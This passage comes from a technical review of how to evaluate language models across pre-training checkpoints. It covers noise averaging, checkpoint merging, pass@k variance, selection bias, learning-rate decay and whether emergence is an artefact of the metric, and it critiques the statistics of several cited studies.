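If the noise at each checkpoint is independent with standard deviation s, the average of n scores has a standard deviation of s ÷ √n. For example, averaging five checkpoints would reduce a standard deviation of 0.4 points to 0.18. The reduction is smaller if the errors of neighbouring checkpoints are positively correlated.

Heineman and colleagues tested this by averaging the last five checkpoints of each DataDecide model before comparing the 25 text collections. They used models with 60 million weights to predict how models with 1 billion would rank, and scored the models by the probability of the correct answer (in bits per byte) instead of accuracy.

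| Benchmark | Decision accuracy, final checkpoint (%) | Decision accuracy, averaged scores (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 30 tasks | 68.9 | 71.3 | +2.4 |
| HellaSwag | 92.4 | 94.0 | +1.6 |
| TriviaQA | 83.5 | 84.6 | +1.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 92.1 | 92.0 | −0.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 65.8 | 65.6 | −0.2 |
| PIQA | 72.5 | 72.0 | −0.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 90.0 | 89.3 | −0.7 |
| SocialIQA | 79.9 | 79.0 | −0.9 |

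The paper's text reports an improvement on all but two tasks, but its table shows declines on these five and no change on several others. The gain on the 30-task average amounts to about seven of the 300 pairs, and the largest decline is about three pairs. Changes this small could easily differ with a different set of 25 text collections.

With accuracy and similar scores instead of probabilities, decision accuracy on the 30-task average rises much more, from 62.2% to 77.3%. However, no single task improves by more than 2.3 points, and decision accuracy on an average of several text-generation tasks falls from 62.1% to 50.1%. The 15.1-point gain is therefore an unreliable guide to what averaging would achieve elsewhere.

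Averaging the small models' scores also reduced the error of extrapolations to a 13-billion-weight model on 20 of 30 tasks. On GSM8K, the error fell from 7.5 to 3.9 points, but on HumanEval it rose from 7.7 to 8.9. In a third test, on stopping runs early, the researchers replaced each score with an exponential moving average, which gives progressively less weight to earlier checkpoints. At almost every point in training, the smoothed scores predicted the models' final ranking better than the raw scores did.

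A result from a single checkpoint can be badly misleading. In a September 2026 study, Yamaguchi and colleagues tested a warm-up on artificial symbol sequences. They evaluated their models on BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one. For one model with 500 million weights, the warm-up appeared to add 2.93 points at the last checkpoint, step 10,000. But the average effect over the six checkpoints from step 5,000 to step 10,000 was −0.28 points, and scores were higher with the warm-up at only two of the six. The average over the five checkpoints before the last was −0.92 points.

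The average does not show that the warm-up did harm. The six differences have a standard deviation of 2.02 points, so even if they are independent, the standard error of their mean is about 0.8. The last checkpoint also comes at the end of the learning-rate decay, so it may differ from the other five for a reason other than noise.

In the same study, the risk depended on the benchmark. When the researchers averaged over checkpoints, the estimated effect on BLiMP changed sign in six of 12 combinations of model size and training data. The estimates with and without averaging differed by 1.5 points on average. For the mean of ten other benchmarks, the effect changed sign in none of the 12, and the average difference was 0.54 points. At a single checkpoint in a longer run, the model with the warm-up was 15.5 points behind on BLiMP but 1.6 points ahead on the mean of the ten other benchmarks.

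While a model is improving, an average over recent checkpoints understates its current score. If the score rises by 1 point per checkpoint, the average of the last five is 2 points too low. Two runs remain comparable if both use the same window and improve at similar rates. If one improves faster, the same window understates its score by more.

### Merging the weights instead

Wang and colleagues propose a different way of using neighbouring checkpoints in *MaP*, short for merging and pass@k. They average the weights themselves and test the resulting model. If θ_T stands for all the weights at checkpoint T, the merged model is

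merged weights = (θ_T + θ_(T−1) + … + θ_(T−N+1)) ÷ N

Training continues from the latest ordinary checkpoint, so merging affects only the measurement. At the next checkpoint, the window moves forward by one.

The argument for merging treats each checkpoint as a point on a smooth path plus random noise in its weights. If the noise has variance V and is independent between checkpoints, merging N of them reduces the variance to V ÷ N. If the average correlation between them is r, the variance is

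V ÷ N × (1 + (N − 1) × r)

Merging four checkpoints removes 75% of the variance if their noise is uncorrelated, but only 37.5% if the correlation is 0.5. In their test of window sizes, Wang and colleagues saved checkpoints 12.5 billion tokens apart, and they argue that the noise is practically independent at that distance. They base this on theory about how training noise fades with time and did not measure the correlation in their own checkpoints. A persistent deviation in some weights would violate the assumption of independence.

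The formula describes noise in the weights, but merging is meant to reduce noise in the score, and the two are related in a complicated way. Near a low point of the training loss, random deviations in the weights tend to make a model worse, so cancelling them out can make the merged model better than every checkpoint used to build it. Wang and colleagues observed this and consider it an advantage over averaging scores, since an average can never exceed the best score. They regard the merged model as a better estimate of the ability reached at that stage, close to what the model would show after learning-rate decay. However, the merged model never existed during training, and if merging helps one training recipe more than another, part of the difference between their trajectories comes from the merging.

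In a test on 14 benchmarks, merging four checkpoints raised Kendall's τ, the rank correlation between score and training step, on all but one. On RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions, it rose from 0.24 to 0.75. On MMLU it fell from 0.25 to 0.20. Larger windows did not always help:

| Benchmark | No merging | 4 merged | 8 merged | 12 merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
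| RACE | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| CMATH (Chinese school mathematics) | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| HumanEval | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.44 |

Wider windows leave fewer points to correlate. The τ values for windows of 12 appear to come from nine points, since most of them are values that τ can take with exactly nine points. Nine independent random scores would give a τ with a standard deviation of 0.27, so many of the differences in the last column could be due to chance.

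### Overlapping windows

Neighbouring merged models share most of their checkpoints, and this alone makes a trajectory look more regular. The effect is easiest to calculate for averaged scores, but it applies to merged weights as far as noise in the weights carries over to the score. When a window of four moves forward by one, three scores stay and one replaces another, so

change in the average = (newest score − score that drops out) ÷ 4

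Suppose that the true score rises by 0.1 points per checkpoint and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A checkpoint then scores higher than its immediate predecessor 56% of the time. If merging produced independent scores with a quarter of the variance, this would happen 61% of the time. With overlapping windows, it happens 71% of the time, and the extra 10 percentage points come from the shared checkpoints. Pairs that are four or more checkpoints apart share none and don't get this increase, so the effect on τ over a long run is smaller.

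Overlapping windows are a more serious problem when there is no trend. The average τ stays at zero, but individual runs drift up or down more smoothly, which produces larger positive and negative values. For 20 independent scores, τ has a standard deviation of 0.16. By a standard approximation for correlated data, this rises to about 0.3 after averaging in overlapping windows of four, and to about 0.4 with windows of eight. A τ of 0.4 from windows of eight is therefore weak evidence that a model improved.

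This also affects the paper's significance tests. For a 1-billion-weight model on HumanEval, the complete method raised τ from 0.133 to 0.492, with a p-value of 0.009 against the hypothesis of no trend. If that test treated the overlapping windows as independent, it understated the uncertainty by a factor of almost two, and correcting this would make the result non-significant. The paper's 95% interval of 0 to 0.892 already suggests more doubt than the p-value does. Using windows that share no checkpoints would avoid the problem but leave far fewer points. Comparing merged weights with averaged scores over the same windows would also be fair, because both would have the same overlap.

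### Sampling several answers with pass@k

Merging cannot remove the randomness that arises when a model writes its own answers. For that, Wang and colleagues use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a question is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Evaluators usually sample n answers, where n is at least k, and count the number c that are correct. They then calculate the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain at least one correct answer:

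estimate = 1 − (ways to choose k of the n − c wrong answers) ÷ (ways to choose k of all n answers)

Wang and colleagues argue that the estimate has a much lower variance than a single answer. Their approximate formula for the ratio of the two variances is

k² × (1 − p)^(2(k − 1)) ÷ n

The ratio is small if n is large or the question is easy. But the test of different values of k used only 16 answers per question, so each question's pass@16 score came from a single group, which either contained a correct answer or didn't. If the model solves a question 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 16 answers is 56%. The variance of pass@16 is then 0.56 × 0.44, or about 0.246, which is about five times the variance of a single answer (0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475). Pass@16 has more variance than a single answer whenever the success rate is below about 12%.

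Pass@16 also changes more when the model improves, so comparing variances is not enough to tell which score is better for detecting progress. The last three columns below show the expected rise in the score when the success rate on one question goes up by 1 percentage point, divided by the score's standard deviation.

| Success rate | Variance, one answer | Variance, pass@16 | Rise ÷ noise, one answer | Rise ÷ noise, average of 16 | Rise ÷ noise, pass@16 |
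|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.126 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 5% | 0.048 | 0.246 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 30% | 0.210 | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Pass@16 is much better than one answer on very hard questions, but worse on questions the model often gets right, because pass@16 is already close to 100% on those. The plain average of the same 16 answers is better than pass@16 in all three rows.

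Yet in the measured trajectories, pass@16 had the highest τ on GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and MBPP. On GSM8K, τ was 0.72 for pass@16, 0.55 for the model's single most probable answer, and 0.50 for the average over 16 sampled answers. This is probably because pass@16 gives more weight to hard questions, on which a model may keep improving after its average has levelled off. If so, pass@16 tracks whether the model can reach a correct answer at all, and a developer who cares about dependable answers still needs the average.

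On multiple-choice questions, repeated attempts mostly reward guessing. Four independent random guesses among four options include the right one 68% of the time. On CMMLU, τ fell from 0.91 when only the model's most probable answer was scored to 0.30 with pass@4. Wang and colleagues therefore use pass@k only when the model writes its own answer.

They tested both techniques on three models and four benchmarks (GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and MBPP), which gives 12 combinations:

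| Method | Average τ, 1 billion weights | Average τ, 4 billion | Average τ, 8 billion | Combinations with lower τ than the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: one checkpoint, one answer | 0.635 | 0.640 | 0.652 | – |
| Five checkpoints merged | 0.786 | 0.705 | 0.733 | 3 |
| Pass@16 | 0.710 | 0.714 | 0.722 | 4 |
| Both | 0.799 | 0.779 | 0.808 | 1 |

The paper gives 0.562 as the average for pass@16 on the smallest model, but the four values in that row average 0.710. Those values show that pass@16 made the trajectory more regular overall, whereas the printed average would mean the trajectory became less regular.

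The combination had the highest τ in eight of the 12 cases. Merging alone did better in the other four, including HumanEval on the smallest model (0.705 against 0.492). On MATH with the 4-billion-weight model, the combination's τ was 0.617, lower than both the original (0.663) and pass@16 alone (0.812). Each model was trained only once, so these exceptions may be noise.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether pass@16 predicts which models will be better after further training. They gave 12 small models different learning-rate schedules for the last tenth of pre-training, then fine-tuned them all the same way. When the models were ranked using one answer per question, half of the 66 pairs of models changed order after fine-tuning, which is no better than chance, compared with 15 pairs when they were ranked by pass@16. By the paper's formula, sampling 16 answers takes about 11.5 times as much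 compute as sampling one.

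## Which checkpoints are compared, and at what learning rate

A comparison between two checkpoints can be misleading even when both scores are accurate, if one checkpoint was chosen for its high score or if the two were saved at different learning rates. A checkpoint saved at the peak learning rate usually scores lower than a finished model trained on the same number of tokens.

### Picking the best checkpoint

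If a run's true score has stopped changing, its highest-scoring checkpoint is the one with the largest positive noise. If the noise is independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s, the best of several scores exceeds the true score by these amounts on average. The last column uses s = 0.4 points, which is about the noise in a 1-billion-parameter model's ARC-Challenge scores late in training.

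| Checkpoints to choose from | Average excess | Excess if s = 0.4 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56s | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1.16s | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.54s | 0.6 |
| 30 | 2.04s | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.51s | 1.0 |

Comparing the best of 30 checkpoints from a new recipe with the last checkpoint of an old one therefore favors the new recipe by about 0.8 points. Taking the best of 30 from both runs removes this bias only if the two runs' scores are equally noisy. If the new recipe's scores fluctuate twice as much, it still leads by 0.8 points on average, although neither model is better. The bias from picking the best checkpoint is smaller while scores are rising quickly, because only the last few checkpoints then have a realistic chance of scoring highest.

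One remedy is to choose the checkpoint before seeing any scores, for example the last one or the one at a given number of tokens. Another is to split the items, choose the checkpoint on one half and report its score on the other. If the fluctuations on the two halves have a correlation of 0.5, the best of 10 checkpoints on the first half exceeds the true level on the second half by 0.77 standard deviations instead of 1.54. The remaining excess is real, since this checkpoint does answer more questions of this kind correctly, and that helps someone who will use exactly this checkpoint. It is still misleading for comparing recipes, where fixing the checkpoint in advance is safer, because the advantage may be gone 1,000 steps later.

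Picking the lowest score has the same bias in reverse. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) guarded against this bias when studying a temporary drop in accuracy on a name-completion task. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". An item counts as right if the model gives the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one, so chance is 50%. The released Pythia model with 160 million weights reached its lowest accuracy, 31.7%, at step 2,000. The researchers also used one set of names to choose the lowest checkpoint and another to test it, and this procedure selected the same checkpoint. On new names and new sentence patterns, that checkpoint's accuracy was 34.2%. Accuracy also fell below chance in all nine further runs, so the drop itself is well established.

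### How spacing affects the date of a change

The timing of the low point is less certain. Dahiya and Blondin also tested a separate 160-million-weight run with checkpoints every 50 steps around the drop, and its low point came at step 2,850. The released run has checkpoints only every 1,000 steps there. If its accuracy fell and recovered smoothly, its true low point could be anywhere between steps 1,000 and 3,000, which includes step 2,850. Accuracy may also have changed differently in the two runs. Keeping only every twentieth checkpoint of the denser run and finding the lowest would show how much of the difference could come from spacing alone.

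Wider spacing can miss an event completely. The loss curve does not show the drop, because the model's loss on ordinary text kept falling during it. If an event lasts w steps and the developer saves a checkpoint every d steps, with d greater than w, the chance that a checkpoint falls within the event is w ÷ d. A 500-step dip therefore has a 50% chance of being missed when checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart.

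Researchers can only narrow down when a score crosses a threshold to the interval between the last checkpoint below it and the first one above it. For Pythia's earliest checkpoints, each interval ends at twice the step where it began. Later checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, which doubles the step count between steps 1,000 and 2,000 but raises it by only 0.7% between steps 142,000 and 143,000. Spacing also limits what researchers can say about how fast a score rises, because a rise that takes 50 steps and one that takes 900 look equally sudden if each falls between two neighbouring checkpoints.

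### Linear and logarithmic axes

The first 1,000 of Pythia's 143,000 training steps take up 0.7% of the width of a linear axis, but 58% of a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1. The choice of axis can make the same scores look like steady learning or sudden improvement.

Suppose a score rises evenly from 25% to 65% over 100,000 steps. The curve is a straight line on a linear axis. On a logarithmic axis, it is nearly flat until step 10,000, where the score has reached only 29%, and the other 36 points come in the last fifth of the plot. A reader could easily mistake this for an ability that emerged late. A score that gains the same number of points with every tenfold increase in steps appears to level off on a linear axis, so a reader could make the opposite mistake and think the ability emerged early.

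Plotting steps instead of tokens adds another distortion if the batch size changes during the run. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese model with 8.6 billion weights whose batch size quadrupled between two phases of pre-training. The first phase took 3,000,000 steps for 6.3 trillion tokens, and the second took 500,000 steps for 4.2 trillion. The second phase fills 14% of a step axis but 40% of a token axis, so on a step axis the same rate of learning per token looks four times as steep in the second phase as in the first.

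### Dating a change with an algorithm

Change-point detection uses a formula instead of visual judgement to date a change, but the result still depends on the method and the spacing of the checkpoints. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a small model for 30,800 steps and saved checkpoints at irregular intervals, more often early on. They tested it on BLiMP's 67 categories of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. For each category, they tracked the gap between the two kinds of sentence and used two methods to date its main change.

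The first method, which they call CUSUM (cumulative sum), tries every checkpoint t as a dividing line and calculates

difference = |mean gap after t − mean gap up to t|

The change point is the checkpoint with the largest difference. The second method, from the software library ruptures, divides the series into segments so that the values within each segment are as alike as possible.

| Model's preference during training | Categories | Average step, CUSUM | Average step, ruptures |
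|---|---|---|---|
| Right early and late | 34 | 7,351 | 6,234 |
| Wrong early, right late | 9 | 20,367 | 6,994 |
| Wrong early and late | 24 | 5,542 | 6,798 |

The two methods' estimates of when the middle group changes are more than 13,000 steps apart, and the gap is even larger for some individual categories. For sentences with causative verbs, CUSUM places the change at step 30,000 and ruptures places it at step 8,200.

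Part of the disagreement may come from the CUSUM formula. If the gap changes by the same amount from each checkpoint to the next, the difference between the mean gap before the dividing line and the mean gap after it is the same wherever the line is placed, so the date depends only on noise. The noise in this difference is greatest when the line is near either end of the run, because one of the means then covers few checkpoints. With 20 checkpoints and noise of standard deviation s, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.75s if the line comes after the second checkpoint and 0.45s if it comes in the middle. The formula therefore tends to date a gradual change near the beginning or end of the run.

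Methods that minimise squared deviations within segments have a different bias. They place the change in a steady rise at the middle checkpoint, which in this series comes well before the middle of training because the early checkpoints are closer together. Manna and colleagues used a variant of ruptures that also responds to changes in spread, but a similar bias could help explain why their three averages are so close. They conclude that the model's main grammatical structure is in place by about step 6,000. That conclusion would be stronger if removing some of the early checkpoints left the dates unchanged.

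### A checkpoint from the wrong run

Sometimes a published checkpoint contains the wrong weights. Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) found in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* that the public checkpoint for step 116,000 of the 1-billion-weight Pythia model contains weights from a different run. The weights at steps 115,000 and 117,000 are close to each other, but those at step 116,000 do not fit between them. The error has been there since the first upload, and users cannot fix it.

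Wang, Tang and Qi excluded every measurement that involved the faulty file. Their method uses the five most recent changes between checkpoints to predict how the weights will move, so the file affected all six starting points from step 116,000 to step 121,000, and the earlier ones whose predictions ended at step 116,000.

Benchmark accuracy may not reveal such an error, because another run of the same recipe can have a similar score. But such runs often disagree on individual questions, so in a count of flips, many questions would probably appear to be learned or forgotten at step 116,000 and then flip back at the next checkpoint. Checkpoint merging is especially vulnerable, because averaging the weights of separately trained networks usually ruins the model. With windows of four checkpoints, the faulty file would enter four merged models.

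### Why a mid-run checkpoint looks weaker

At a high learning rate, the weights keep overshooting the values that would give a lower loss. They settle when the rate falls. Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, describe the loss at any step as the result of these two processes:

loss = L₀ + A × S₁^(−α) − C × S₂

S₁ is the sum of the learning rates at all steps so far, which roughly measures how far the weights have travelled. S₂ measures the benefit of lowering the rate. A reduction does not take full effect at once. Counting m steps since it began, its contribution to S₂ is

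reduction × (1 − 0.999^m) ÷ (1 − 0.999)

and S₂ is the total of these contributions. For a model with about 600 million weights, the researchers obtained L₀ = 2.628, A = 0.429, α = 0.550 and C = 0.411.

With these values, the formula predicts a loss of 2.83 after 20,000 steps at a constant learning rate of 0.0002. If the rate instead falls evenly to zero over the last 4,000 steps, the predicted loss is 2.78. At the constant rate, the model would need about 34,000 steps to reach that loss. These predictions are fairly trustworthy at this scale, because Tissue and colleagues fitted the formula to runs of 20,000 steps and then predicted the loss in runs of 60,000 steps with different schedules, with an average error of about 0.2%. At this loss, that is an error of 0.006, much smaller than the 0.05 difference between the two schedules.

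The shape of a trajectory therefore depends partly on the learning-rate schedule. A run with a constant rate can appear to level off and then improve abruptly during the final decay. A cosine schedule spreads the benefit of decay over a much longer period, so part of the improvement between any two of its checkpoints comes from the falling rate. The formula also predicts that the loss will rise temporarily when developers raise the rate again at the start of a new stage, so a low score at that point is not necessarily a sign of forgetting.

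### Matched runs of 20 and 40 billion tokens

The most direct test is to compare a mid-run checkpoint with a separate model that finished training at the same number of tokens. Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) did this in *EvoLM* with 1-billion-parameter models. They trained one model on 20 billion tokens and another on 40 billion, each with a complete learning-rate schedule, and took checkpoints at 20 and 40 billion tokens from a 160-billion-token run. They tested all four on six multiple-choice benchmarks, then fine-tuned them on 100,000 examples and tested them on the two easiest levels of MATH.

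| Model | Six benchmarks, average (%) | MATH level 1, one answer / pass@16 (%) | MATH level 2, one answer / pass@16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens, complete run | 46.43 | 2.75 / 17.85 | 3.36 / 15.10 |
| 20 billion tokens, checkpoint | 46.07 | 2.52 / 11.44 | 1.90 / 12.64 |
| 40 billion tokens, complete run | 49.38 | 2.97 / 17.96 | 3.36 / 14.88 |
| 40 billion tokens, checkpoint | 49.06 | 1.37 / 9.38 | 2.68 / 8.72 |

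The checkpoints scored lower in every comparison, but the gap varied. On the six benchmarks it was 0.3 to 0.4 points, which could be seed noise because the researchers trained each model once. The single-answer results on MATH depend on very few problems. At 20 billion tokens, the complete run solved 12 of the 437 level 1 problems and the checkpoint solved 11. The pass@16 results are stronger evidence because the complete run solved 78 problems and the checkpoint solved 50. Qi and colleagues attribute the gaps to the checkpoints' lack of learning rate decay and to differences in how often the models trained on the same data, but their experiment cannot separate these causes.

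The table also shows when a lower absolute score distorts the measured change. On the six benchmarks, accuracy rose by 2.95 points between the two complete runs and by 2.99 points between the two checkpoints, so either pair would have led to the same conclusion about the gain. On MATH level 2, however, pass@16 barely changed between the complete runs (down 0.2 points) but fell by 3.9 points between the checkpoints, from 113 to 78 of 894 problems. The drop between the checkpoints is too large to be explained by the choice of questions, so a researcher with only the checkpoints might have concluded that the extra pre-training damaged the model's ability to learn mathematics from fine-tuning.

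### Branching off and decaying

Training a separate model for every point on a trajectory is expensive. Liu and colleagues used a cheaper method for LLM-jp-4. They kept the main run at a constant learning rate, and at three points they copied the model and lowered the rate to zero on the copy. If p is the fraction of the decay completed, the rate on each branch was

rate = peak × (1 − √p)

so it had already halved a quarter of the way through. The branches ended at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens. Each decay lasted 100,000 steps, or 0.21 trillion tokens. The main run and its branches together need about 6.7 trillion tokens of training, whereas three separate runs of those lengths would need 12.6 trillion.

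Scores on every branch rose quickly after the learning rate began to decay. All three branches used the same data mixture as the main run, so a change in data cannot explain the rise. The final checkpoints of the branches are also easier to compare with one another than a mid-run checkpoint is with a finished model.

The branches are still not perfectly matched, because a 100,000-step decay is 10% of the training before the first branch but only 3% of the training before the third. In the team's trial runs, longer decays gave better results over the range they tested, so the later branches may understate progress slightly. Making each decay a fixed share of the training so far would avoid this but take more compute.

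Averaging the weights of recent checkpoints takes even less compute, since it needs no extra training. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping, 2025) tested it on seven tasks, including translation, speech recognition and image classification. Averaged checkpoints from a long run performed about as well as a run with a shorter decay schedule. Averaging over about 1% of the run worked best. At a constant learning rate, though, averaging gave worse final results than decay on every task except one, whose scores varied widely. Once the rate had fallen to zero, averaging barely improved results.

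None of those tasks was language-model pre-training, but the results agree with *MaP*'s argument that a merged model approximates a model after learning-rate decay. If a run includes decay, averaging will tend to raise the scores of mid-run checkpoints more than those of final checkpoints, which reduces the measured gain between them.

### Whether decay helps every run equally

If learning rate decay always lowered the loss by the same proportion, researchers could compare runs without it and correct for it afterwards. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in diffusion language models, which turn masked or random tokens into text over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Decay over the last 20% of training lowered the loss by 2.45%, with a 99% interval of ±0.138 percentage points, and left the best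 learning rate and batch size about the same.

If learning-rate decay lowered every checkpoint's loss by the same percentage, about 2.5%, it would be quite safe to compare undecayed checkpoints with each other. Their order would be the same as after decay, and the differences between their losses would be only about 2.5% larger. Comparing an undecayed checkpoint with a decayed one would still be unfair, because at a loss of 2.5 the decayed model would have an advantage of about 0.06.

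Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, re-examined this conclusion with ordinary language models and found that the benefit of decay varied. They trained models of up to 1.7 billion weights on up to 300 billion tokens, with many combinations of learning rate and batch size. Decay generally helped more with a high learning rate or a small batch. Its benefit tended to grow as training continued and was larger for larger models. The best learning rate after decay was up to four times the best rate before it. The true ratio could be higher, because the best rate before decay was always the lowest one they tried.

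Suppose run A uses a low learning rate and has a loss of 2.80 halfway through training, while run B uses a high rate and has a loss of 2.83. If learning rate decay lowers A's loss by 0.04 and B's by 0.09, A ends at 2.76 and B at 2.74. A developer who compared their losses before decay would have picked A, the worse run. Because the benefit of decay grows during training, undecayed checkpoints can also understate how much a model improves late in training.

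The two studies used different training objectives, optimizers and ways of scaling the learning rate with model size, any of which could explain the disagreement. Von Rütte and colleagues also based their finding mainly on models with 25 million and 85 million weights, and estimated the undecayed loss for their two largest sizes by extrapolation. For ordinary language models, the evidence suggests that the benefit varies, since Tissue and colleagues also found that it grows with model size and the number of decay steps. All three studies measured loss, so they do not show how much the effect on benchmark accuracy varies.

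### When the training data changes too

Developers often switch to more carefully chosen data just as they start to lower the learning rate. Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026), in *EngGPT2*, describe an Italian model with 16 billion weights that went through three stages of pre-training:

| Stage | Tokens | Learning rate | English educational web text | Fine-tuning-style data (maths, code, general) |
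|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 billion | Rises to 0.00012, then falls | 52% | 0% |
| 2 | 1.5 trillion | Constant at 0.0001 | 48% | 13% |
| 3 | 400 billion | Falls from 0.0001 to almost zero | 21% | 41% |

Accuracy on a fixed subset of MMLU rose from about 25% (chance level) at the earliest checkpoints to about 55% at the end of the third stage. The improvement during that last stage has at least two possible causes, the new data and the falling learning rate, and their effects cannot be separated using one trajectory.

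Dividing the total gain among the stages is also difficult. The first stage ends after the learning rate has decayed, while the second ends at a constant rate, so subtracting their final scores would probably understate what the model learned in the second stage. The third stage ends with the learning rate almost at zero, so its gain includes the benefit of decay. A table of gains by stage should therefore give the starting checkpoint for each gain and the learning rates at the start and end of the comparison.

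Training four branches from the last checkpoint of the second stage would separate the effect of the new data from that of learning rate decay. Two branches would keep the old data and two would switch to the new data. In each pair, one would keep the learning rate constant and the other would lower it. Suppose the branch with old data and a constant rate ends at 45%, decay alone gives 48%, new data alone gives 49%, and both together give 54%. Decay then adds 3 points by itself, new data adds 4, and the remaining 2 points of the 9-point gain come from combining them.

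Liu and colleagues used branches to choose the data for the second phase of LLM-jp-4's training. They trained eight branches from the checkpoint at 3.8 trillion tokens, each for about 210 billion tokens and with a different combination of five changes to the data. Only adding a large set of mathematical texts met their criteria for an improvement, and only on one of two sets of benchmarks (p = 0.025). This is fairly weak evidence, because if none of the changes had any effect and the ten tests were independent, at least one p-value would still fall below 0.05 about 40% of the time. Eight branches are also too few to separate the effect of a single change from the effects of certain pairs of changes.

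The main run gives clearer evidence about decay because the team changed the data and lowered the learning rate at different times. The team introduced the new data at 6.3 trillion tokens and began the decay after about 10 trillion. Scores rose gradually in between, then sharply once the learning rate started to fall, especially on GSM8K and on BIG-Bench Hard with step-by-step reasoning. By then the model had trained on the new data for almost 4 trillion tokens, so the data change alone is unlikely to explain the sharp rise.

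## Scoring the same checkpoints by accuracy, likelihood and estimated ability

Learning-rate decay and new data change the model itself. A trajectory can also change shape when the model's answers stay the same and only the scoring rule is different. Suppose that an arithmetic problem has an answer of ten tokens, that the model samples each token from its probabilities, and that the answer counts only if all ten are right. If each token is right with probability p, given the correct tokens before it, then

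exact-match accuracy = p¹⁰

The values in the table are for a hypothetical benchmark of 500 such problems in which each token is four bytes long. Bits per byte is the negative base-2 log probability of the correct answer, divided by its length in bytes.

| Probability of each correct token | Bits per byte | Expected wrong tokens per answer | Exact-match accuracy | Expected right answers out of 500 |
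|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 5 | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| 60% | 0.18 | 4 | 0.6% | 3 |
| 70% | 0.13 | 3 | 2.8% | 14 |
| 80% | 0.08 | 2 | 10.7% | 54 |
| 90% | 0.04 | 1 | 34.9% | 174 |
| 99% | 0.004 | 0.1 | 90.4% | 452 |

Raising p from 50% to 60% adds half a point of accuracy, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 24 points. If p grows steadily during training, accuracy stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. Having only 500 problems in the benchmark exaggerates the effect. At p = 50%, a model has a 61% chance of getting none of them right, so it would probably look completely incapable.

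Many evaluators take the most probable token at each position instead of sampling. The score on one problem then goes from 0 to 1 in a single step, when the correct token leads at all ten positions. Multiple-choice accuracy has a similar threshold, because an item turns right when the correct option overtakes the strongest wrong one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, writes this kind of score as

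accuracy = probability that Z > τ

where Z is a continuous score and τ is the threshold. Across a whole benchmark, the rise is sharp only if many items cross the threshold at about the same time.

### The argument that emergence comes from the metric

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) questioned whether such abilities appear sharply and unpredictably. They argued that a model's error per token falls smoothly with size, and that the apparent jump comes from researchers' choice of a score that distorts this improvement. They also attributed it to test sets too small to measure low accuracies and comparisons with too few large models.

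Researchers tested GPT-3 models of four sizes on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. For answers of four or five digits, accuracy jumped as model size increased. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the token changes needed to turn an output into the correct answer, performance improved smoothly with size. Using more test problems, they measured above-chance accuracy in even the smallest models.

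Four model sizes are too few to establish how sharp a change is, since the largest model had 26 times as many weights as the next largest. Checkpoints of a single run are much closer together, so they are better suited to measuring this.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examines claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks. Two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for more than 92% of the claims. This share is hard to interpret on its own, because metrics used for many tasks will also produce many of the claims. The paper's rescoring experiments are more direct evidence. In one, jumps in the multiple-choice accuracy of LaMDA, a Google model family, disappeared under the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities.

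To look for emergence across all BIG-Bench metrics, Schaeffer and colleagues used a score that divides the total change in performance by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes (the square root of the median squared change). The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% score only 8.5, below the threshold for emergence, despite the obvious jump at the end. The formula would work even worse on training trajectories, because a perfectly even rise over 100 checkpoints would score 99.

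### Replies to the argument

The survey also cites tasks that appear to jump under continuous metrics, including modular arithmetic and translation into the phonetic alphabet. The most relevant reply for pre-training is *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), in which Du, Zeng and colleagues plotted the benchmark scores of intermediate checkpoints against training loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens.

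On eight of 12 benchmarks, scores improved from the beginning. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores climbed. The checkpoints of all three sizes fell on nearly the same curve of score against loss, so loss predicted the scores better than model size or computation did.

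Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score:

Brier score = average over items of the sum over options of (target − probability)²

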